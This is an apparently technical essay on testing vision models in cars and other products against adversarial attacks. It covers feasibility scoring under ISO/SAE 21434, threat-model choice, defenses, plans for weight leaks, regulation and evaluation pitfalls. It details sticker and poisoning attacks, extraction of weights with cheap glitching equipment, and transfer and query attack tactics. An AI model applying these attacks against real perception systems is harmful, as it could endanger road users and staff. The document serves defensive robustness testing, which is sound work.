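Analysts often disagree about the scores. In a 2022 paper that Breier and Hou cite, Greiner and colleagues reported from a car supplier's point of view that the method gives inconsistent results that often don't reflect reality. They singled out the window of opportunity, a factor that analysts interpret in very different ways. Kamtam and colleagues, whom Breier and Hou also cite, found that this factor doesn't distinguish remote attacks from physical ones, and they estimate it by simulation instead of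 expert judgment.

Analysts could defend different scores for a sticker attack, from 0 to 10, depending on which period of time they consider. One might consider the time available to study the car, which is unlimited for an owner. Another might consider the seconds needed to put a sticker on a sign, and a third the few moments when the right car drives past it.

Breier and Hou work out how far such choices can move a rating. They take an electromagnetic pulse that makes a chip skip the check on its startup software, and change only who carries out the attack:

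| Attacker | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| The first to develop the attack, on their own unit | 27 | Very low |
| A workshop that repeats a known attack | 15 | Medium |
| A stranger who repeats it on someone else's car | 21 | Low |
| An owner who repeats it | 11 | High |

The same chip gets all four ratings, and its actual resistance to the pulse is the same throughout.

Choosing another of the annex's methods removes the disagreement but also most of the information. One of them looks only at the route of the attack and rates anything that needs physical access as very low. Another uses the exploitability score of CVSS, a common system for rating software flaws, which multiplies four numbers:

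E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the route, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges it needs and U for whether a user has to take part. For a physical route, V is 0.20 and the other three numbers multiply to at most 0.556, so E can't exceed 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. Under either method, the feasibility of extracting weights from a purchased car is rated very low, whether the maker encrypted them well or left them in a readable file. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci, in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards*, cite an earlier finding that the three methods are neither equivalent nor interchangeable. They also note that the standard sets no threshold at which a maker has to act, so two companies could treat the same risk differently.

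A more basic objection is that it may not make sense to add the five factors together. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure the effort needed to attack a small network that recognizes German road signs. They used a poisoning attack, in which the attacker plants altered images in the training data. Altering half of the training images reduced accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, 1,037 seconds, 9% of a desktop processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. Schröder and Breier found no consistent way to combine steps, seconds and hardware into one number, so they report the three separately, along with a fourth value for the damage.

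Their measurements have weaknesses too. Every step counts as one, whether it means choosing a trigger pattern or training a whole classifier, and the 17 minutes leave out the time an attacker would need to gain access to the training data. One poisoning attack on one undefended network also isn't enough to establish how to measure effort against perception models in general. But the objection does apply to the annex's points, which convert unlike things to a single scale at fixed rates. Bespoke equipment and confidential information each add 7 points, for instance, though a wealthy attacker with no contacts inside the company would find the equipment much easier to get. Breier and Hou's dominance test avoids the problem because it compares time with time and equipment with equipment.

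### Finding an attack and repeating it

Much of the disagreement in the electromagnetic example comes from failing to separate finding an attack from repeating it. People who evaluate smart cards, such as bank cards, have long rated the two separately. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) calls these phases identification and exploitation, and gives a script published on the internet as an example of what makes an attack easy to repeat. According to the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), which applies the practice to login software, identification generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill.

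ISO/SAE 21434 makes no such distinction. A carmaker can add one, but shouldn't copy the smart-card numbers into the car table, because smart-card evaluators use different points and bands. On their scale, a product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating (GlobalPlatform, 2026, slides). The numbers also change over time. The version that now applies in the EU is dated December 16, 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2025).

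The split suits any product on open sale, because a buyer can do the difficult work in private and the maker learns about it only if the buyer publishes or uses the result. Vehicles often stay on the road for more than ten years, which gives others plenty of time to repeat the attack. Breier and Hou therefore rate a hardware attack by how hard it is to repeat, unless there is evidence that the difficult work must be redone for each unit. They also assume unlimited access whenever all units share the secret, because an attacker can use any unit, including one from a scrapyard.

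Rating followers separately from pioneers changes the result for the illustrative extraction path. A follower with a published procedure might extract the weights in a week and make a sticker within the month, with moderate skill and the same equipment. This scores 12 points (4 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4), which is high feasibility, compared with 30 for the pioneers.

Reusing a finished sticker pattern takes even less effort. Somebody who downloads the pattern needs a color printer, an afternoon and no skill, for a total of 1 point. Repeating an attack on a smart card, by contrast, may again take laboratory equipment. Once a working sticker pattern is public, the effort needed to repeat the attack doesn't depend on how the pattern was found, so it can't help a tester decide between defending against extraction and defending against surrogates. The effort needed to find the attack can help, provided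 that the tester treats that rating as temporary.

Breier and Hou also say that a maker needs evidence to rate extraction "very low" before anyone has attacked its product, because that rating implies that the hardware resists attack. How much evidence it needs depends on the harm and on whether the result would apply beyond one unit. For a secret shared by a whole fleet, with major or severe harm, they want test results from production hardware, and the maker has to use the follower's score until it has them. The sign recognizer's weights fit this description if a misread sign could injure someone, so the extraction path would need a laboratory report to support the 30 points in the table and would score 12 without one.

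This rule is strict, but the low price of attack equipment supports it. The guide prices voltage-glitching equipment from tens of dollars and cites a team that copied an instrument cluster's complete software in about three days. Of the ten published attacks on car parts that Breier and Hou reviewed, seven went in through a debugging, startup, diagnostic or update function, so checking those functions is an efficient way to start. However, all ten attacks succeeded, so the review can't show whether the rule demands too many tests. The guide's reference scores cover only the hardware, and Breier and Hou leave sensor deception to a separate interpretation, so the sticker half of each path still depends on the analyst's judgment.

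### Published ratings of perception attacks

Two groups have rated attacks on driving perception under ISO/SAE 21434. In *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) scored 38 published attacks on cameras and the software behind them. They gave black-box attacks 0 points for the knowledge they require, gray-box attacks 5 and white-box attacks 11. All five physical-world attacks they rated high-risk were black-box, and most used projectors or lasers. All six they rated low-risk were white-box, including printed images and stickers, although most could do major or severe harm.

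These results depend partly on the scoring. An attacker can get white-box access to openpilot by downloading it, so the knowledge score for that attack should be 0, but this scale would give it 11. Subtracting those 11 points from any total in the low-feasibility band (20 to 24) leaves 9 to 13, which counts as high feasibility. The scoring also relies on the threat model each paper states, though an attack built with white-box access may also work through a surrogate.

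Kühr and colleagues also left out elapsed time, arguing that it means little for attacks that exploit hardware characteristics, but kept the bands unchanged. Removing a factor worth up to 19 points makes attacks look easier than they would under the full method. They also replaced the window of opportunity with the distance at which the attack worked, giving 0 points for attacks from up to 100 meters away and 10 for those that need the attacker within 10 centimeters. Distance is easier to agree on than opportunity, but it doesn't account for whether the attacker could first practice on their own car.

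Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, gave a medium feasibility rating to a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road, because it "needs physical proximity". They gave the same rating to placing a specially made object in the scene, and a high rating to poisoning the training data, citing "easy injection". They published no points for these ratings, so a reader can't tell what would change them.

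The rating for poisoning looks doubtful for a carmaker that trains on images from its own cars. Schröder and Breier's attacker had to alter half of the training set, which would be hard for an outsider. The rating is more plausible for a carmaker that downloads public datasets without checking them. As with the white-box scores, feasibility depends on who has access to what in a particular product, so a rating for driving perception in general involves guesswork.

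Sticker attacks were rated low feasibility in one assessment and medium in another, and they rate high under the illustrative scores for the sign recognizer. Before using a published rating, a tester should rescore the knowledge factor from the product's own inventory, because that factor alone can move an attack by two feasibility bands.

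## Choosing the threat model for a safety test plan

A feasibility rating measures how much work an attack takes, but it doesn't determine which attacks a product must withstand before it goes on sale. Many researchers would give the test attacker the model's weights, since no attacker can do better than one who has them. Others object that such attackers hardly exist outside laboratories, and that preparing for them makes a model perform worse in ordinary use.

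### The case for giving the attacker the weights

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, argues that a model that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box one, but not the other way around. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and use queries or a surrogate model instead. If the best white-box attack fails, every attack by someone who can alter the same things but knows less will also fail.

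This is true of the best possible white-box attack, which may not be the one the tester runs. On the digit classifier with gradient masking, for instance, random search did far more damage than a gradient-based attack. Researchers have often made the mistake of testing their own defenses with weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) got around seven of nine recently published defenses.

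White-box testing can also reveal failures that have nothing to do with attackers. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of catching a failure:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

An attack actively searches for failures. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a powerful attacker can't make a system fail, it is unlikely to fail by chance. For self-driving cars, this may be a better argument for testing than the threat of real attacks, since they concede that attackers may have little financial motive to harm a car. But a model that fails a white-box test isn't necessarily dangerous in ordinary traffic, because a sticker that took thousands of gradient steps to design may have no natural counterpart.

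The maker also has practical reasons to test against white-box attacks. It already has the weights, so it can compute gradients directly instead of estimating them from queries. Cars stay in use for more than a decade, and one leak of the weights in that time would be enough to give every attacker white-box access.

### The case for testing likely attackers

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no attacks that used adversarial examples. They then studied about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector had classified with low confidence in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that were decades old.

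Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing, and the number of queries was a poor measure of how long the work took. Apruzzese's group therefore wants threat models to count human effort. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion, still cites the group for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients.

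In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues complain that most papers on defenses study "toy games" unrelated to any particular security problem. Their best-known example is the stop sign. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes expertise and may not fool the car, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, which works every time, in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway.

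Kevin Eykholt, who led the sticker studies of 2017 and 2018, argues with Ahmed and colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that reviewers accept generous assumptions in papers on attacks but expect defenses to be almost perfect. They describe an attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse has white-box access to the detection model, but getting that access would probably require help from the hospital's technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether. They also point out that a model is usually a small part of a larger system, yet all 31 defenses against adversarial examples in a well-known IBM library work on the model alone.

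### How each side answers the other

The evidence that real attackers don't use gradients comes mostly from spam, phishing and network intrusion, where simple tricks work and attackers can try thousands of times, so it may not apply to cameras. Incident databases can also list only what somebody recognized as an attack, and a car missing a sign because of a sticker looks much like an ordinary detection failure. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

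Whether attackers use gradients may not matter much, either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow the same strategy with random search instead of gradients. If so, a tester can use gradients to quickly find what a patient attacker might find by trial and error. This reasoning applies to an owner who can practice on the product, but not to a vandal who gets no feedback.

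Much of Gilmer and colleagues' criticism is about what the attacker can alter. They couldn't find a convincing real case in which an attacker has to make changes that nobody can notice, though many papers on defenses assume this. For example, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. A tester can limit what the attacker alters separately from what the attacker knows, for instance by providing the model's weights but allowing only printed stickers on a public sign. That attacker knows more than most real ones but can't do anything physically unrealistic.

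The objection that an attacker could knock the sign over is stronger, and it suggests a useful test, which is to remove the sign and see whether the car still stops safely at the junction. If it does, because it has a map or sees the crossing traffic, then hiding the sign gains an attacker little, with or without the model's weights. Other attacks have no equivalent as simple as knocking over a sign. People notice a fallen sign and put it back up, but they may ignore graffiti for months, and hardly anyone would notice a thin white strip on the road like the one that sent a Tesla into the oncoming lane.

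Another good argument for realistic testing is that almost every model fails an unrestricted white-box test. If the attacker can change every pixel, an undefended classifier's accuracy usually falls to around zero. A test that every product fails doesn't help a maker choose between two products or decide when one is ready. Realistic physical limits make the test more informative. In Wang and colleagues' estimates, white-box stickers hid a sign from the model for a vehicle's whole approach between 5% and 45% of the time, depending on the attack.

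### PubDef, a defense against one likely attacker

The two sides also disagree about how much accuracy a maker should give up for robustness. The standard defense against white-box attacks is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on adversarial examples computed against it. This training makes the model more robust but also more likely to make errors on ordinary images.

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to avoid this drawback by defending against only one kind of attacker. The attacker downloads a public model trained for the same task, builds an adversarial example on it and submits the result to the target. This attacker can't train a surrogate or run a query attack. The defender can therefore roughly predict the attacks and train on adversarial examples built from the same public models.

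They first considered training a separate model against each of four public surrogates and choosing among the models at random. With the best selection probabilities, this would give 73% accuracy under attack. A single model trained against all four surrogates had at least 90% accuracy against each. They settled on three or four surrogates that had been trained in different ways, because adding more hardly helped.

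The table gives accuracy in percent. The "attacked" columns show the worst result from 264 transfer attacks, which combined 24 public models with 11 methods.

| Defense | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef did better than adversarial training in every column, and most of the attacks used surrogates or methods that PubDef wasn't trained on. The adversarially trained ImageNet model dates from 2020, so newer ones may do better.

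A white-box attack reduced PubDef's accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack reduced it to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to defend against queries raised the accuracies under Square Attack to 79.8% and 78.9%, respectively, but cut PubDef's lead on clean images from 10.8 percentage points to 3.9.

Sitawarin and colleagues intend PubDef to be combined with secret weights to stop white-box attackers and query detection to stop query attacks. They say it suits only models whose weights can stay secret, and that attackers can reverse-engineer a model once users have it. Most products on open sale therefore can't rely on it. They tested only small changes spread over the whole image, so their results don't cover sticker attacks.

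The ImageNet figures give a rough idea of when a defense is worth its cost in accuracy. Let p be the share of images that an attacker has altered, and let k be how much more harm an error does under attack than at other times. Adversarial training loses 17.4 points on clean images and gains 36.2 on attacked ones, so it reduces the total harm if

k × p × 36.2 > (1 − p) × 17.4

If one image in 10,000 is adversarial, k must be more than about 4,800. For PubDef, which loses only 1.8 points and gains 63, k must be more than about 290. k may well be large because an attacker can pick a dangerous moment, but 4,800 is a high threshold. A sign recognizer has far fewer labels than an ImageNet classifier and might lose less accuracy, so a maker should repeat the calculation with its own model.

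### A decision rule

The maker can always run white-box attacks, because it has the weights and the attacks take little compute. It is harder to decide which attacker's results should determine whether the product is ready for release.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defense to depend on a secret if the secret is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A fresh random number for each image qualifies. A fixed one added to every output doesn't, since an attacker can work it out by subtraction. For a product that people can buy, it makes sense to extend the second condition to extraction from the hardware. The following rule, which is a proposal and not part of any standard, applies these conditions to the weights:

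1. Consequence of failure. If the worst thing the whole product can do under attack is a nuisance, let the likely attackers' results decide. If it could injure someone or cause a comparable loss, continue.
2. Ease of purchase. If the attacker can buy a unit, let the white-box results decide, unless laboratory tests show that the weights are very hard to extract. If the weights are already public, no such exception applies.
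3. Life of the secret and speed of replacement. For weights that pass the second step, estimate how much of the time an attacker would have the current version. If that share is too high, the white-box results decide. Otherwise, use the strongest attacker without the weights, and keep the white-box results for the leak plan.

The share in the third step depends on how long a version stays secret (S), how long the maker takes to notice a leak (N) and how long it takes to replace the model everywhere (R):

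exposed share = (N + R) / (S + N + R)

Suppose each version's weights stay secret for three years, the maker notices the leak six months later, and replacement takes another six months. Attackers then have the current weights 25% of the time. Cutting replacement to a week reduces this only to about 15%, because the leak still goes unnoticed for six months.

The formula assumes that each new version takes as long to leak as the last. That is often too optimistic for a product on sale, because a team that has learned to open one unit can open the next version quickly. If extraction then takes a month, and noticing the leak and replacing the version take another month in total, the share is 50%. No study has established what share is acceptable. The maker should choose a limit before seeing any test results, when it has less reason to pick a convenient one.

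### The rule applied to four products

The entries for the four invented products are again guesses, this time about consequences and timing.

| | Sign recognizer | Military drone | Face matching | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst consequence | Injury, if the car acts on signs | Deaths, or a lost battle | Fraud | Injury to staff |
| Can the attacker buy a unit? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
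| What would expose the weights | One successful extraction | One lost drone | A server break-in | One successful extraction |
| Time to replace the model | Months | Days to weeks | About a day | Weeks |
| Whose results decide | White-box attacker | Surrogate attacker at first | Paying customer | White-box attacker |

The threat model for the sign recognizer depends mostly on what the car does with the reading. If the car only shows the speed limit on the dashboard, a wrong reading is usually a nuisance, and the likely attacker is an owner who tries several stickers and keeps the most effective one. If the car brakes or accelerates on its own when it reads a sign, the maker should test the recognizer against stickers designed using its weights. A supplier that sells the same camera for both uses should test for the second use.

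If the drones will fly over enemy territory, and the enemy can extract the weights from a wreck and paint its vehicles to fool the model before the contractor can update the other drones, the contractor should base its decisions on white-box results from the outset. Otherwise, it could start with an attacker who has only a surrogate model.

The face-matching provider can best rely on secret weights because it runs one model on its own servers and can replace it in a day. Its main threat is a customer who uses queries to build an attack, and the second is someone who builds the adversarial image on a public face-recognition model. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that query attacks work less well on real cloud services than research papers claim, so the provider should test attacks on its own service rather than rely on a published success rate. PubDef, combined with a defense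 against query attacks, could be useful here.

The warehouse robot's maker has to base its safety decision on the white-box results, because a patterned parcel could make the robot fail to detect a person, and any business can buy the robot. If a separate laser scanner always stops the robot before it touches anyone, the worst consequence of an attack is a delay, and the maker could instead test against an attacker who knows only the public base model. It would first have to show that the scanner works independently of the camera.

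### Planning for a leak

A maker that relies on secret weights needs a plan in case someone steals them. The simplest plan is to keep spare models. In a test by Zhang and colleagues at RAND, splitting the training data to make the spares lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points against attackers without the weights and raised it by only 2 to 4 points after a theft. By these figures, keeping spares improves average accuracy under attack only if at least 60% to 80% of attacks come from someone with the stolen weights. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping spares only when a white-box attack is very likely.

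Retraining after the theft looks better than keeping spares. RAND's attacker who had the training data and architecture, but not the weights, did 2 points less damage than one who had all three. A thief with the old weights would be in much the same position against a new model trained on the same data. Retraining would therefore protect the maker about as well as the spares, without requiring it to deploy a weaker model in the meantime, but the maker would have to wait while it trained and validated the new model. Neither option would reduce the damage much, because attacks on the old model still transfer.

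*Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) reported much more encouraging results with a different attack. It proposed that each car train its own new models while parked. The car randomly changes the factory model's weights and retrains from there, which can be four times as fast as starting from scratch. Several new models vote on each image, and disagreement among them is a sign of an attack. On small images that included German road signs, attacks built on the factory model fooled a single new model only 7% to 17% of the time.

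In RAND's experiment, by contrast, the attack made the model misclassify about 86% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The attack method probably explains much of the difference. Song and colleagues' attacker looked for the smallest change that would fool the factory model, which may only just cross that model's decision boundary. RAND's attacker took a step of fixed size, which is more likely to cross another model's boundary too. A sticker doesn't have to be a small change either, so a maker shouldn't count on the lower figures. Before a leak happens, it can check whether attacks transfer by designing stickers to fool the old version and testing them on the new one.

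Collecting new training data would make the models differ more, but not every maker can do that. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding et al., 2022) cites a set of 10,015 skin lesion images that took 20 years to collect. The paper's system, Neo, trains each new version on the original data plus some secret artificial images, so the versions differ slightly. It also keeps a filter based on each leaked version. An attack optimized on a leaked model fits that model better than it fits the new one, and the filter blocks images that show this difference.

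Neo withstood 7 to 10 successive leaks, and attacks adapted to it usually lowered that number by less than one. It was designed for models on a company's servers, where each leak requires another break-in. When a maker sends the new model and its filters to every customer, a skilled owner can extract them after each update. Monthly updates could therefore use up all ten recoveries in less than a year.

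The maker can sometimes retrain the model to resist a specific attack. RAND's team simulated small metal reflectors that make vehicles hard to recognize in radar images. On a scale where 100% is perfect, the reflectors reduced the detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining with reflectors in the images brought it back to 56%. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this works because, once an attacker has committed to a fixed method, the defender can collect examples and train on them. An attacker who can redesign the pattern after every update removes that advantage.

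Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, distributing the software takes hours, and training its users takes weeks. They can't estimate how long it takes to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often someone checks. Regular checks of what the cameras missed may therefore shorten the exposure more than a faster update system would.

### What laws and standards require

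Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that makers must address "where appropriate", but it doesn't specify whether to assume the attacker has the model's weights, can send queries or owns a unit. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

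The article also doesn't cover some perception models. The act excludes military systems and leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules. It doesn't count face matching as high-risk if the only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a carmaker to assess the risks, test its security measures before approval and respond to new attacks within a reasonable time. The regulation's list of threats includes extracting proprietary software from a vehicle, so a carmaker can't easily justify leaving extraction out of its assessment. But the regulation doesn't specify which attacker a perception test should simulate or how often an attack may succeed. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, mainly covers errors and faults in the AI system itself, so it doesn't settle the choice of attacker either.

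A carmaker can therefore choose which attacker to test against, as long as it can defend the choice to the approval authority. If the test plan lists the carmaker's answer to each step of the rule, with the evidence for it, the authority can challenge a particular assumption, such as how long the weights will stay secret.

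## Running the tests and reading the results

After choosing a threat model, the tester has to build the strongest attack it allows, because a weak attack makes a vulnerable model look robust. A tester with full access to the model can guard against this by running several kinds of attack, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and comparing the results.

### The order of work

| Stage | What the tester does | What the result can rule out |
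|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | Runs the model, and later the car, on unaltered signs | That ordinary errors explain the failures under attack |
| White-box attack | Designs stickers using the weights | Every attacker who can make the same changes, if the attack is sound |
| Transfer attack | Designs stickers on several surrogates | Only attacks built on those surrogates by those methods |
| Query attack | Improves stickers using the product's answers, up to a stated number | Attackers who use that method, see the same answers and get no more of them |
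| Physical trials | Prints the best stickers and drives past them | Success rates above a limit that depends on the number of drives |

The baseline needs both unaltered signs and signs with a blank white rectangle the same size as the sticker. The blank rectangle shows how many of the missed detections come from covering part of the sign. If the car misses a sign with a blank sticker as often as one with an optimized sticker, the attacker gained nothing from the optimization.

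The tester runs the white-box attack next because it sets an upper limit on how well the other attacks should do. The transfer and query attacks show how close a more likely attacker gets to that limit. They also check the white-box attack, since neither should outperform it. Driving tests cost the most, so the tester prints only the stickers that still work on recorded approaches after simulated printing, distance and changes of light.

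### Gradient masking in numbers

Suppose a recognizer chooses between "stop" and "speed limit", and the attacker controls a single number, the darkness d of a sticker, from 0 to 0.1. Let m be the model's score for "stop" minus its score for "speed limit", and suppose that

m = 4 − 50d

The model reads the sign correctly as long as m is positive, so any sticker darker than 0.08 fools it. The usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope is

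50 / (1 + eᵐ)

With no sticker, the slope is about 0.9. A gradient attack therefore makes the sticker darker and soon passes 0.08.

Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the model's label for any sticker, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. But m becomes 400 − 5,000d, and the slope at the start becomes 5,000 / (1 + e⁴⁰⁰), or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero. The gradient attack never leaves its starting point, and the tester records the model as robust, even though anyone who tries d = 0.1 can fool it with one query.

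Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose scores were so large that nearly every entry of its gradient was zero. It is model A in the table, which gives the percent accuracy of three of the defended classifiers they tested.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.3 | 79.3 | 93.5 |
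| Gradient attack, usual loss | 79.7 | 40.0 | 89.5 |
| Gradient attack, loss unaffected by scale | 41.2 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 48.0 | 20.4 | 35.8 |
| Accuracy under attack that the designers had reported | 43.2 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

The loss in the third row divides the correct label's lead over its nearest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the lead and the gap by 100, so the loss stays the same.

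For all three models, the query attack lowered accuracy far more than the ordinary gradient attack. A gap this large means that the white-box attack is broken, but it doesn't show how vulnerable the model is. On model C, Square Attack left 35.8% accuracy, while a gradient attack with a better loss function left 0%. A gap of a point or two is weaker evidence of a broken attack, because the white-box attack may just need more steps.

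### Published defenses that relied on masking

Several defenses mask the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, the 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner that got around seven of nine defenses, describes three ways this happens. Some defenses include a step that has no usable gradient. Others change the image or the network at random, so the gradient differs on every run. A third group passes the image through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large.

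Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. It replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes only in jumps. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Their results already included the warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%.

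Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass but replaced its jumps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The defense had made the model weaker because its adversarial training used an attack that couldn't find the inputs the model got wrong.

Their paper also lists symptoms that a tester can check for in an afternoon:

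- One gradient step does more damage than many.
- Random changes fool the model where the gradient attack doesn't.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.
- The attack fails on some images even with no limit on the changes.

The test with no limit on the perturbation is the easiest to interpret. An attacker who can replace the whole image can always change the model's output, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is flawed.

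A maker can also mask gradients by accident. The rounding in a car's quantized model does this, so a tester who attacks the shipped file directly may overestimate the model's robustness. The technique that defeated thermometer encoding works here too. The tester runs the quantized model forwards, computes the gradient as if the model didn't round, and checks every finished sticker on the shipped version.

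### AutoAttack and attacks made for one defense

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the logits. The third searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth is Square Attack, limited to 5,000 queries per image.

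AutoAttack includes a query attack, Square Attack, because it doesn't use gradients and so can work even when they are flat or misleading. This matters for model B, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept. The smallest-change attack didn't lower model B's accuracy, but Square Attack cut it to 20.4%. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it, and by that measure model B's accuracy was only 18.5%.

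AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the level the designers had reported on 48 of 49 models from published papers, and by more than 10 points on 13 of them. It makes small changes across the whole image, so someone testing stickers has to rebuild the same mixture of attacks to change only the sticker.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness peculiar to one defense. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) studied thirteen defenses whose designers had nearly all tried adaptive attacks (attacks designed for a specific defense). Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen, using only known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without asking what needed to change. Tramèr and colleagues usually used simpler attacks. They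 looked for the one or two parts that each defense depended on, and chose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to succeeding.

Suppose a supplier adds a filter that rejects images containing a suspicious patch. A sticker designed against the recognizer alone will set off the filter, and the tester may conclude that the defense works. An adapted attack optimizes the sticker to fool the recognizer while keeping the filter's score below its threshold. The same applies to software that compares several frames or checks a map.

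According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), no defense yet does well enough on scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness at once. Adversarial training has held up against adaptive attacks, but its protection doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. A model's robustness to faint changes across an image is therefore poor evidence that it will resist stickers.

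### Faults in black-box tests

Some faults in black-box tests make the attacker look too strong. Suya and colleagues sorted published attacks by the data each one assumes the attacker has. In the most studied transfer setting, the attacker has the target's own training data or data just like it. A real outsider more often has plenty of images that are only somewhat similar, and Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for that case. A supplier's engineers can easily make the same mistake, because the most convenient surrogate is last year's model, trained on the same private images as the target. Testing with that surrogate helps judge the risk from a training data leak, but it exaggerates what an outsider without the data can do.

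Fenaux and colleagues found that using undefended surrogates against a defended target makes the attacker look weak. Stopping the attack too soon does the same. In Suya and colleagues' tests, the surrogates output the attacker's chosen label almost immediately, yet running one attack for longer raised its success on the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. More steps don't always help, though. Another attack's success peaked after about ten steps against an adversarially trained target.

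The tester can save versions of the sticker while optimizing it and try each one on the target. A vandal doesn't get this feedback, so the best version's result applies to an attacker who can test stickers on the target beforehand. To measure the threat from a vandal, the tester should decide in advance when to stop optimizing.

A claim that a product resists query attacks is hard to interpret without the number of queries and the kind of output the attacker received. Suya and colleagues report that at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with access to every score almost always succeeded. A curve of success rate against number of queries is more informative than a single figure, because readers can look up the rate for the number of queries they expect an attacker to make.

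Testers also underestimate the attacker if they start every query attack from scratch. In one experiment, Square Attack needed 2,317 queries on average. Suya and colleagues cut the average to 117 by first trying adversarial examples built on four surrogates and using Square Attack only on the images where those failed. An owner with a car on a bench can do the same with public models, so the query stage should begin with the best stickers from the transfer stage. It should also include attacks that ignore some of the available information, because an attack designed to use the top label's score has done worse than one that looked only at the label.

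### How many drives are enough

If a sticker's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent drives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Drives without a success | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

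A sticker that fails on all thirty test drives could still work one time in eleven. In the four-car study by Wang and colleagues, each combination had only three passes, so a sticker that failed all three might still work more than half the time. The study's 28 failures together are good evidence that the average success rate is low, but weak evidence about any one sticker.

The formula assumes independent drives, and ten drives past the same sign on the same sunny afternoon are nearly one drive repeated. If the tester makes k drives in each session and r is the correlation between drives in a session, n drives are worth roughly

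n / (1 + (k − 1)r)

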